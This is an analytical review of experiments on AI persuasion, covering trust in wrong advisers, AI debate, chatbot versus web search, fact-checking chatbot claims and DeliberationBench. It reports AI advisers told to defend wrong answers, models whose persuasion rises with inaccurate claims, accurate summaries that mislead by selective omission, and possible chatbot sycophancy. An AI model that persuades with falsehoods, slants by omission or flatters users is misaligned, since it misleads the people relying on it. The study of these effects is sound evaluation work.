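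### Questions with undisputed answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, mostly avoided disputes about the answer key by asking about physics, probability, logic and facts. University students answered 30 two-option questions, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, GPT-4.5 instructed to defend a particular answer. In the first four conversations the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. On the fifth question it disagreed with every student, which made it right for about half of them.

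In the first experiment, with 123 students, accuracy on the first four questions rose from 50% to 58%, averaged over the three groups. On the fifth question, 79% of the students switched to the adviser's answer, but accuracy changed little, from 51% to 47%, because about as many switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The students' average confidence on the fifth question also rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where 0% is a coin toss and 100% is certainty. These figures correspond to credences of about 0.60 and 0.88 in the chosen answer. If every student had held these average credences, the average Brier score would have worsened from 0.26 to 0.42, and a count of correct answers would not show most of this harm.

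Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after every conversation. An adviser that had been right on the first four questions persuaded 95% of them on the fifth, while one that had been wrong on all four still persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, students never saw the correct answers, and the adviser persuaded about 90% of them whatever its record.

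The third experiment made persuasion harder by having the adviser always defend the wrong answer on the last question, which the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Among students who had a conversation and saw the correct answers along the way, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67%, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Among those who had a conversation but did not see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

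Jones and colleagues point out that people rarely get such prompt feedback in ordinary life, and never get it on some historical and political matters. If a question has no correct answer, nobody could provide the feedback. A person who asks an AI such questions cannot use its record on them to learn how far to trust it, and would have to rely on its record on other questions.

Jones and colleagues measured persuasion by whether students adopted the adviser's assigned answer, so someone who disputed a few of the correct answers could still accept how often the adviser persuaded people. Measuring changes in accuracy and describing an adviser as helpful or unhelpful both require the answer key.

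### Two AIs on opposite sides

AI debate is a proposed method for helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The idea is that an adviser may find it harder to deceive people when someone is there to contradict it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. The debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could question both copies. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side.

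| Judges' beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's summary presents 15.2 and 4.7 points as the two groups' improvements, but these are the gaps in final accuracy between debate and the single adviser. The 15.2-point gap for mainstream judges is large mainly because the single adviser made them less accurate. The 4.7-point gap for sceptical judges was not statistically significant, and 2.7 points of it existed before the conversations began.

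The single adviser is also a demanding comparison, because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The combined results from the different kinds of session that Rahman and colleagues report show that judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. Debate brought accuracy to only 70.1% overall, so an adviser known to be honest would have been more useful, but debate is valuable when nobody knows whether the adviser is honest.

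The claims and their labels came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out suitable claims, using criteria such as whether people could verify them and whether they would stay current, and then selected the final 121 by hand. The sceptical judges were initially almost as accurate as the mainstream ones, so the answer key was not simply a list of mainstream opinions.

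The answer key and the AI could still share errors, because Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources that may have included the articles the labels were based on. Mainstream judges changed their answers in 24.1% of debates and 38.3% of sessions with a single adviser, a result that does not depend on the labels.

### Looking things up with an AI

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information and don't ask it to take a side. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, compared this use with searching the web. In the main experiment, 1,147 people in the UK rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search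 engine and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a control.

Doing research increased participants' agreement with true statements and reduced their agreement with false ones, whichever tool they used. Luettgau and colleagues estimated this combined effect as a coefficient of 0.26 in a statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), not as points on the seven-point scale. The estimated coefficient for the difference between the chatbot and the search engine was only 0.02. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

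The title's claim that the chatbot was as effective as search is a little too strong. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The results are compatible with no difference, but also with a difference half as large as the effect of doing the research.

In another experiment, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing views made no clear difference to belief in the true and false statements. The persuasive version had to use accurate information and argued for randomly chosen political opinions, not the false statements, so this result does not show that people can resist a lying chatbot.

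The answer key is the weakest part of the study. Luettgau and colleagues took the true statements from reports by think tanks with different political orientations, which guards against one-sided selection but not against mistakes. They counted "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" as true, but renewables provide about half of the UK's electricity and a much smaller share of its total energy, which includes petrol and gas for heating. They counted "Some scientists have claimed that lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates" as false, although it is true if even a few scientists have said so.

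If most of the key is right, the finding that research improved people's knowledge probably holds, because a few bad statements could not easily produce it. The comparison between chatbot and search is less reliable, because errors in the key would affect both groups equally only if the two tools gave the same answers to the doubtful statements. For example, if chatbots explained the difference between electricity and energy more often than search did, the chatbot group would have scored lower as a result.

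Luettgau and colleagues measured political opinions separately from knowledge and did not mark them as true or false. Participants rated statements such as "Immigration is a good thing for Britain overall" before and after their research. Afterwards, they agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The estimated effect was 0.23, nearly as large as the effect on knowledge, and was about the same for chatbots and search engines. The researchers did not call this change better or worse. The experiment cannot show whether people changed their opinions because of the facts they learned or because the material they found favoured one side.

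The study also reports a measure of "extremism", which counts how often people crossed the midpoint of the scale. Crossing the midpoint is a belief switch, and people can do it without becoming more extreme, for example by going from mildly conservative to mildly progressive.

### How well the questions pass the tests

The table compares the four studies by three of the tests for an answer key.

| Study | Clear wording? | Would informed people converge? | Independent key? |
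|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, since others can check the answers |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mostly | Mostly | Partly: experts wrote the labels, but the debaters had reference sources |
| Costello and colleagues | Varies with the participant | On most theories | Doubtful: a language model did the checking |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Not always | On many statements, but not all | Mostly, but some answers are wrong or debatable |

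Letting participants choose their own conspiracy theories makes the conversations more realistic but the wording less predictable. A common topic was a cover-up at Area 51, a secret American air base. A statement that the government hid what happened there could refer to captured aliens or to the testing of spy planes, which the government really did conceal. The AI had less influence on this topic than on any other that Costello and colleagues compared. They could reduce the problem by separating the different claims that such a statement can cover and reporting the results for clearly false theories on their own.

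The quality of the key matters most when a study finds no difference, because independent errors shrink real differences. If one in ten of the political statements had the wrong label, a true difference of 0.13 between chatbots and search would appear as about 0.10. Wrong labels would also make a real advantage for truth harder to detect. Jones and colleagues also looked for such an advantage, which is useful because errors in their key would be unlikely to hide it.

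### Whether true claims persuade better

Being right seems to help an AI persuade people mainly when they already know enough to judge its arguments. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students had little confidence in their answers to the last question, and the adviser persuaded 82% of them when it was wrong and 76% when it was right. The difference was not significant, and the second experiment also found no advantage for being right on the last question. On the first question, which students had answered with high confidence, the adviser persuaded 84% when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, with both experiments combined.

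Because the adviser disagreed with the students, those who heard a true answer had been confidently wrong and those who heard a false one had been confidently right. True answers may have persuaded more students only because people who are confidently wrong are easier to persuade. However, some students in the third experiment received only a hint that stated an answer without reasons, and Jones and colleagues found that true hints were no more persuasive than false ones. If confidently wrong students were easier to persuade in general, true hints should also have been more persuasive. The arguments therefore probably contributed to the difference in the conversations.

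Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern. A single adviser who disagreed with a judge changed the judge's answer 74.7% of the time when the adviser was right and 50.7% of the time when the adviser was wrong. Wrong advisers still lowered overall accuracy by about as much as right advisers raised it, because most judges had started with the correct answer and so more of them could be misled than corrected. An AI that argues for right and wrong answers equally often can therefore leave a population no better informed, even if each person is easier to persuade of the truth than of a falsehood.

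The choice of questions may also hide an advantage in arguing for the truth. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, and students in a preliminary test averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Rahman and colleagues looked for claims whose false versions sounded plausible. In both cases the AI had unusually good material for defending a wrong answer, and arguments for the right answer might do better on easier questions.

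The participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments were all unsure of their theory, so the nearly equal average effects in the first two experiments fit this pattern. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. The AI could make many people slightly more willing to believe a theory, but it was better at getting a smaller number to abandon one.

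After an AI had promoted a theory to participants, Costello and colleagues also had an AI correct the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about the harm to participants, but it isn't a fair comparison of how well truth and falsehood persuade, because the correction came last and participants had just read that the first AI had probably misled them. A fair test would also include people who heard a debunking first and were then told that it was misleading.

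Debunking had its clearest advantage in what people said they would post online. In the fourth experiment, the share of participants who would post in support of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than nine points, and neither model's increase was quite statistically significant. Costello and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for truth in what people share. But people may also avoid posting about conspiracy theories because they fear looking foolish, and that fear would discourage them from sharing a true theory too.

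## Checking the factual parts when the conclusion cannot be checked

Evaluators who have no answer key for "The Seattle General Strike of 1919 was a failure" can still write one for much of the evidence people cite when arguing about it. They can score people's beliefs about the statements that have defensible answers, then report how far people moved on the rest of the question without calling that movement good or bad. They can also fact-check what the AI said. Both methods can expose an AI that persuades people with falsehoods, but they are much less able to expose one that persuades people by choosing which truths to tell.

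### Splitting the Seattle question

To split the statement, evaluators list the claims that each side relies on and ask what kind of answer key each claim could have. The dates are easy to key, but the demands need more care. Records show whether the shipyard workers got their raise. It is harder to say what all the strikers hoped to gain, because workers from several other industries stopped work in solidarity (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025, *Generating the Past*). Evaluators could therefore key "The shipyard workers won higher pay" as false, but they should hesitate to key "The strikers achieved none of their aims" as true.

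Nobody can currently settle the causal claim "The strike made later strikes less likely", so evaluators should keep people's ratings of it but not score them. The last part is the standard for failure, such as "A strike that wins no raise has failed". No document about Seattle could show whether this standard is right.

Suppose the hypothetical reader whose credence rose from 0.40 to 0.70 had also rated these parts.

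| Statement | Before | After | What evaluators report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strike lasted less than two weeks (true) | 0.60 | 0.90 | Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.01 |
| The shipyard workers won higher pay (false) | 0.50 | 0.10 | Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.01 |
| The strikers organised kitchens (true) | 0.30 | 0.30 | Brier score stays at 0.49 |
| The strike made later strikes less likely | 0.50 | 0.70 | Shift of 0.20, unscored for now |
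| A strike that wins no raise has failed | 40% agreement | 65% agreement | Shift of 25 points, no verdict |
| The strike was a failure | 0.40 | 0.70 | Shift of 0.30, no verdict |

Her average Brier score on the three keyed statements improves from 0.30 to 0.17. She knows more about the strike's length and its effect on wages, but not about the kitchens, which the AI never mentioned. She has also come to agree more with a standard by which the strike failed, and evaluators have no grounds for calling that change a gain in accuracy. If her standard had stayed the same, they could have said she was applying it to better information.

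The ratings do not show how much of the 0.30 shift came from the facts. An experiment could estimate this by randomly assigning people either to talk with the AI or to read a plain list of the facts it used. If credence rose by an average of 0.30 among people who talked with the AI but only 0.10 among those who read the list, something else in the conversation must account for the difference. The AI might have stressed the lost raise, or argued for a particular idea of failure.

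### Fact-checking the AI's claims

Someone has to write the parts of a split question before the experiment, which takes a lot of work if a study covers hundreds of topics. Checking the AI's claims afterwards is easier on a large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 language models tried to persuade people in the UK on political issues. They recorded how far attitudes moved on a 0-to-100 scale and did not mark any political position as correct.

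The researchers measured accuracy separately. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the AI's messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short justification with links to its sources. The average rating was 77, and 81% of the claims were rated above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

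To test the model's ratings, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 of the messages. The correlation between the fact-checkers' average ratings and the model's was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear match. This is good evidence that the model could tell more accurate messages from less accurate ones. It is weaker evidence for the 81% figure, because a model that rated every claim ten points too high would have the same correlation. The researchers chose messages spread evenly across the range of accuracy. Most messages overall were fairly accurate, and similar messages are harder to rank, so the correlation would probably be lower in a random sample.

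An AI can also avoid this kind of check by making few checkable claims. Each model's accuracy figures leave out conversations in which it made none. A chatbot that relied on moving stories or appeals to fairness might change many people's attitudes while making almost no claims that could be scored.

### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective strategy, offering many facts and evidence, moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

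The models also became less accurate when they made more claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims in the first case, and at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate in the second. People who talked with the model when it was told to use facts therefore received more true claims and more false ones. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they believed and remembered, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test.

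Training had mixed effects. In one method, a second model predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the AI sent that reply. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but had no clear effect on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions. These conversations had an average persuasive effect of 15.9 points. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in them, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

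The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up information, and it persuaded people no better than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. That experiment was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the two results suggest that much of the persuasion would remain without the errors. An AI could then have a perfect accuracy score and still greatly change people's views on questions whose answers cannot be checked.

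### Claims about candidates

Choosing between two candidates involves many factual questions and a judgement about what matters in a leader. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, that measured preferences separately from the accuracy of claims. More than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the AI to be respectful and stick to facts.

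The conversations moved preferences toward the AI's candidate by about two to three points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had initially opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland around their 2025 national elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats in all three countries moved potential voters toward the candidate they had liked less. In another experiment, support for a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts moved by more than ten points.

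Most of the AI's claims were accurate, but the AI made substantially more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-leaning candidates. This was true across countries and language models. Vargiu and Nai think the cause may be an imbalance in the information the models contain. Or the fact-checking may have leaned left, which would produce the same pattern. Evaluators could test this by having checkers from both parties rate a sample of the claims without knowing which AI had made them.

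If the difference is real, it gives voters a reason to distrust part of what they heard from the AI that supported the right-leaning candidates. It does not show that the left-leaning candidates were better, because an advocate can be careless even when supporting a good candidate. Evaluators can report the difference without deciding who should have won.

### Accurate summaries that move opinions

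The participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical event usually expects information. Shu and colleagues studied this situation in their experiment on summaries of the Seattle strike and the 1968 student protests. Besides Wikipedia's text and GPT-4o's default summaries, they used two sets of deliberately slanted summaries. They produced these by giving GPT-4o survey questions with liberal or conservative answers, then asking it to summarise the events. They report that all the AI summaries were factually accurate.

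On the five-point scale, where higher numbers are more liberal, opinions averaged 3.67 after the liberal summaries and 3.36 after the conservative ones. Wikipedia and the default summaries fell in between. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal summaries shifted the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

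The default summaries provide weaker evidence than the slanted ones that accurate text can move opinions. The difference from Wikipedia was statistically significant overall, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis by Shu and colleagues found moderate support for no effect in each group.

Karell and colleagues, an overlapping team, report results on factual knowledge from what appears to be the same experiment. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each event. Those who read the default AI summaries scored about half a standard deviation higher than those who read Wikipedia, and those who read either slanted version also scored higher than Wikipedia readers. The conservative summaries produced slightly higher scores than the other AI versions.

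Together, the two papers come close to splitting a question into its factual parts and its conclusion. People who read either the liberal or the conservative summary scored higher on knowledge than people who read Wikipedia, but the two groups' opinions ended up 0.31 points apart. The knowledge scores don't reflect this gap, partly because Karell and colleagues picked questions that people could answer from any of the texts. This made the comparison fair, since no group was asked about facts it had never seen, but the test did not cover any fact that one summary included and another left out.

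The results for the conservative summaries are evidence against the idea that readers of the default summaries became more liberal simply because they learned more about the events. Readers of the conservative summaries learned at least as much and moved in the opposite direction. Karell and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, so comparing it with the default summaries shows that the two sources lead to different opinions, but not which of them is slanted.

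GPT-4o also tended to give liberal-leaning summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and race riots, when the prompt did not ask for a slant. The experiments date from spring 2024, so newer models may lean differently. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, Karell suggests that such modest effects could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot test it because participants read two summaries in one sitting.

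### How selection works

A writer can influence readers with accurate statements by choosing what to include, what to put first and how much space to give it. One summary of the Seattle strike might open with 65,000 workers stopping work together, then describe their kitchens. Another might open with the strikers going back without a raise and mention the kitchens in half a sentence. A fact-checker who rated each claim separately could rate both summaries as fully accurate.

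Selective evidence misleads readers most when they assume it is a fair sample. Suppose ten facts bear on whether the Seattle strike made later strikes less likely. Five of them each double the odds that it did, and the other five each halve them. A reader who starts with a credence of 0.50 and hears all ten should end at 0.50. If an AI tells her all five facts that raise the odds and only one that lowers them, her odds rise to 16 to 1, a credence of 0.94. Every fact is true, and she weighs each one correctly, but she mistakenly ignores how the AI chose them.

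David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* paper and the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, makes the same point in an article on the AI research website AIhub: "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." Even an accuracy score of 100% would not rule this out.

### Whether omissions can be scored

Evaluators can score omissions only if they have a list of the facts the AI should have mentioned. They could draw up this list before the experiment and count how many of the facts the AI mentioned. In the example above, the AI mentioned all five facts from one side and one of the five from the other, for a total of six out of ten. An AI that mentioned three from each side would also score six, so evaluators should report the coverage of each side separately.

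Historians who disagree about the strike may also disagree about which facts belong on the list. Historians on each side could nominate facts, and evaluators could keep those that the other side accepts as true and relevant. Someone who thinks the strike failed can still agree that the kitchens are relevant to the argument that it didn't. This method would identify some serious omissions, but it would miss facts that only one side considers relevant. It would also treat all facts as equally important unless the historians agreed on weights.

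Evaluators could also test whether an omission affected people's beliefs. After people have talked with the AI, a randomly chosen half would read the facts it left out. The other half should read something too, such as a restatement of facts the AI had already given, because people may respond to whatever they read last. If the facts about the kitchens lowered the average credence that the strike was a failure from 0.70 to 0.50, the omission probably had a large effect. If the average stayed the same, the omission probably mattered little to these readers.

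This test measures influence without assuming that either 0.70 or 0.50 is correct. But irrelevant facts, such as a scandal about a strike leader, can also influence people. Evaluators can therefore use the test to identify which omissions affected readers, but they still have to argue that a fair account would have included the omitted facts.

### Whether the split is itself an interpretation

Someone could object that splitting a question into parts introduces an interpretation without the evaluator noticing. An evaluator who divides the Seattle question into demands, concessions and wages has already treated the strike as a wage dispute. An evaluator who sees it as an experiment in workers running a city would ask about kitchens and essential services instead. The two could get different results even if neither answer key contained an error.

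The measured improvement depends on the number of questions as well as their subject. The hypothetical reader's average Brier score improved by 0.13 on three keyed statements. Suppose the evaluator had added four more questions about services the strikers organised, and her answers to each had been as wrong as her answer about the kitchens, both before and after. The average improvement would have been only 0.06, even though her beliefs were the same. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting each part separately, though readers may still look first at an overall average.

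People can also mistakenly treat part of the remainder as factual. Karell and colleagues explain their choice of events by writing that the student activists succeeded and the Seattle strikers did not. Many historians would accept this as a brief description, but putting it in an answer key would settle the question that the split was supposed to leave open.

Some evidence suggests that people and language models draw the line between checkable and uncheckable claims in similar places. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the number of checkable claims that GPT-4o found in a message and the number that professional fact-checkers found. But similar counts don't show that they picked the same claims. The test also used single messages, in which the AI had already decided what to discuss. Someone who splits a historical question into parts must first decide what those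 parts should cover.

The best reply to the objection is that evaluators can publish the list of parts they split the question into, so critics can challenge each one. A historian who rejects the verdict "the strike was a failure" can usually say only that she disagrees. With the list, she can say that the wage question is fine, that the question about the strikers' aims belongs in the remainder, and that the list covers too little of what they organised. Other people can then judge each complaint, and some complaints will have clear answers even though the original question has none.

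Even with this reply, the split is not neutral, and a critic may reject the whole list because she thinks it misunderstands what a general strike is. But the reply does mean that evaluators can correct many mistakes without starting again. If a critic shows that a keyed statement is really a matter of judgement, they can remove it and recalculate the scores from the ratings they already have. They cannot recover answers to questions they never asked, such as what participants believed about the kitchens before talking with the AI. Evaluators should therefore publish the split and invite objections before the experiment begins.

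## Comparing AI influence with the effect of public deliberation

After scoring the factual parts of a question, evaluators may still want to know whether an AI influenced people well on the rest, such as whether the government should impose a wealth tax. Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx designed *DeliberationBench* for these questions. It compares the AI's effect on opinions with the effect of a process that people on both sides could accept as fair, so it doesn't require a correct answer.

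In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue and answers the same survey before and after. If support for a wealth tax rises in such a poll, an AI that also raises support has moved people in the same direction as informed discussion. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that an AI should influence a single user's views much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would have.

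### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford University in the 1980s, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times. They first survey a random sample of citizens, who rate each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Participants then receive briefing materials with the main arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again.

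Many polls now take place online. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that randomly assigns people to video rooms of about 5 to 12. Software manages the queue of speakers and gives each one up to 45 seconds at a time. After the discussion, the group drafts, edits and ranks its questions for the experts. In some polls, a control group answers both surveys without reading the briefing or joining a discussion.

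Hewitt and colleagues think this process avoids the usual worries about persuasion because talking with people who disagree isn't tied to either political party, participants measurably gain knowledge, and they change their minds mostly for reasons they recognise and endorse. Fishkin emphasises the reasons most. In a passage quoted by Colorado Politics (2026), he writes that people in deliberation "do not just acquire information" but also weigh the arguments for and against a proposed action.

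### The experiment

The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. Three of the polls, from a series called America in One Room, supplied 29 proposals about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 came from the Meta Community Forum, a poll about chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta.

They then randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of the topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the control group discussed travel. The researchers wanted to observe the models' ordinary behaviour, so their only instruction to the models for the policy discussions was to keep their name and maker secret. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

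About 44% of the people who discussed a topic said the conversation changed their views. Their ratings moved an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting movement in either direction, though some of this is noise.

To compare the AI with the polls, the researchers calculated the average change in support for each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that if there were no real association, one at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time. In the control group, the researchers found no evidence of an association for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

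They conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. That is probably right, but the p-values overstate the contrast with the control group. The control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 who discussed the topic, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the two associations differ would be more convincing.

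The six models had similar effects. The only significant difference between them was on targets for cutting emissions, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the 12 topics tested. With only about 43 people discussing each topic with each model, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Participants rated DeepSeek's answers as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities. How much people like a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how it affects their opinions.

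### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation can be high even when an AI and a poll move people in opposite directions on some proposals. Suppose support for three proposals changed by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points in a poll, and by +0.5, +1.0 and +1.5 points after AI conversations. The correlation is 1 because the AI's changes are all one point higher than the poll's. But on the first proposal, the poll lowered support and the AI raised it.

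The result also depends on how the proposals are worded. If the first proposal had been to repeal a tax instead of keeping it, both changes in opinion on it would switch sign, and the correlation would drop from 1 to about −0.28, although nobody's opinion was any different. Evaluators can guard against both problems by also reporting how often the AI and the poll moved opinion in the same direction.

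The average shift in a poll can be the same even when individuals change their views in very different ways. If half the participants move up by two points and half move down by two, the average stays the same, as it would if nobody had moved. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured how much deliberation changes the ranking of participants by how favourable they are. For every pair of participants in the full 2023 Meta forum, which covered four countries, they checked whether the one who was more favourable at first was still more favourable afterwards. On a typical question, about 66% of pairs kept their order among people who deliberated, compared with 69% in the control group. An AI could match the average shift in a poll without prompting this kind of reconsideration.

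### Where AI conversations and polls diverged

Opinions moved closer together in the original polls but not after AI conversations. The standard deviation of the ratings, which measures their spread, fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose after AI conversations, by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The rise was significant compared with the first survey but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07), so the experiment gives better evidence that AI failed to reduce differences of opinion than that it increased them.

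The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican followed a similar pattern. It shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) and grew by 0.03 after AI conversations (p = 0.71). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but other reports on the polls support the result for the polls. According to Stanford News (2021), the parties began the 2019 poll far apart on 26 of its 49 proposals. After a weekend of discussion, they had moved closer on 22 of these, significantly on 19.

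Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, may explain the difference. A Republican in a deliberative poll meets Democrats who defend their views, while a chatbot may help her improve the arguments she already has. The researchers did not test this explanation. A first test could be to send a model the same question from a supporter and an opponent of a proposal and check whether each reply favours the asker's side. The partisan gap might also have shrunk in the polls because people met their opponents in person. Larry Diamond, who worked on the 2019 poll with Fishkin, told Stanford News that participants developed empathy for one another. A chatbot might not produce that empathy even if it never flattered anyone.

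The difference in spread may be less important than it looks. Goyal and colleagues found that opinions also converge among people who simply answer a survey twice. In the 2023 Meta forum, the variance of opinions (the square of the standard deviation) fell by a median of 9.3% among people who deliberated and 5.8% in the control group. In a larger forum in 2022, the variance rose on 28 of 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two in the control group. Good deliberation can evidently widen a disagreement, so evaluators should not automatically count a failure to converge against an AI.

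### From a fair process to good influence

People may trust the result of a deliberative poll because of how the participants reached it, but an AI can produce the same shift in opinion in some other way. The philosopher John Rawls made a related point about gambling in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If people freely make a series of fair bets, the resulting division of money is fair, but only because they actually made the bets. Someone who moved money from one player to another could not defend this by showing that fair bets might have had the same result.

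A poll's result could be treated as evidence of what people would think if they had good reasons. A similar result from an AI would then count in its favour, however the AI produced it. But this uses the poll much like an answer key, so evaluators need to know how often the poll is wrong. Kroner Dale and colleagues explicitly assume that opinions in the polls change mainly because of information, reflection and discussion.

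Goyal and colleagues provide mixed evidence for that assumption. They used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 small groups in a 2021 poll of American students. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further toward it, and so did their members who had said nothing about it. The association was stronger when speakers justified their positions, which suggests that reasons mattered. However, the model counted examples and anecdotes as justification, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already persuaded them.

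The briefing may also introduce error, because somebody has to choose its facts and arguments. *DeliberationBench* concedes that nobody can make this choice neutrally. If a briefing on nuclear power left out the cost of building plants, the poll might show a rise in support that fuller information would have prevented. An AI that mentioned the cost would then appear to have a worse influence than one that did not.

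Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant information had changed since the polls, and they expect many of the 65 proposals to need new polls soon. Chatbots have changed considerably since 2023, so people deliberating about them today might reach different conclusions.

Even a new poll might have given different results with other participants. Organisers could estimate the effect of sampling by splitting a poll's participants at random and comparing the changes in the two halves. Both halves would have had the same briefing and experts, so measuring the effect of those would require repeating the poll with different ones. Random variation also makes the AI's effect look less similar to the poll's than it is. If noise accounts for 40% of the variance between proposals in both the poll and the experiment, a true correlation of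 0.80 will appear as 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48.

Finally, an AI might move people in the opposite direction from the poll because it informed them better. Hewitt and colleagues agree that penalising this would be wrong, and recommend investigating large differences one at a time. They would be most suspicious of a difference that benefits the company that made the AI. For example, one proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. If the poll lowered support for this and a company's chatbot raised it, the company would need to explain the difference. But investigators need some standard other than the poll to decide whether the AI or the poll informed people better.

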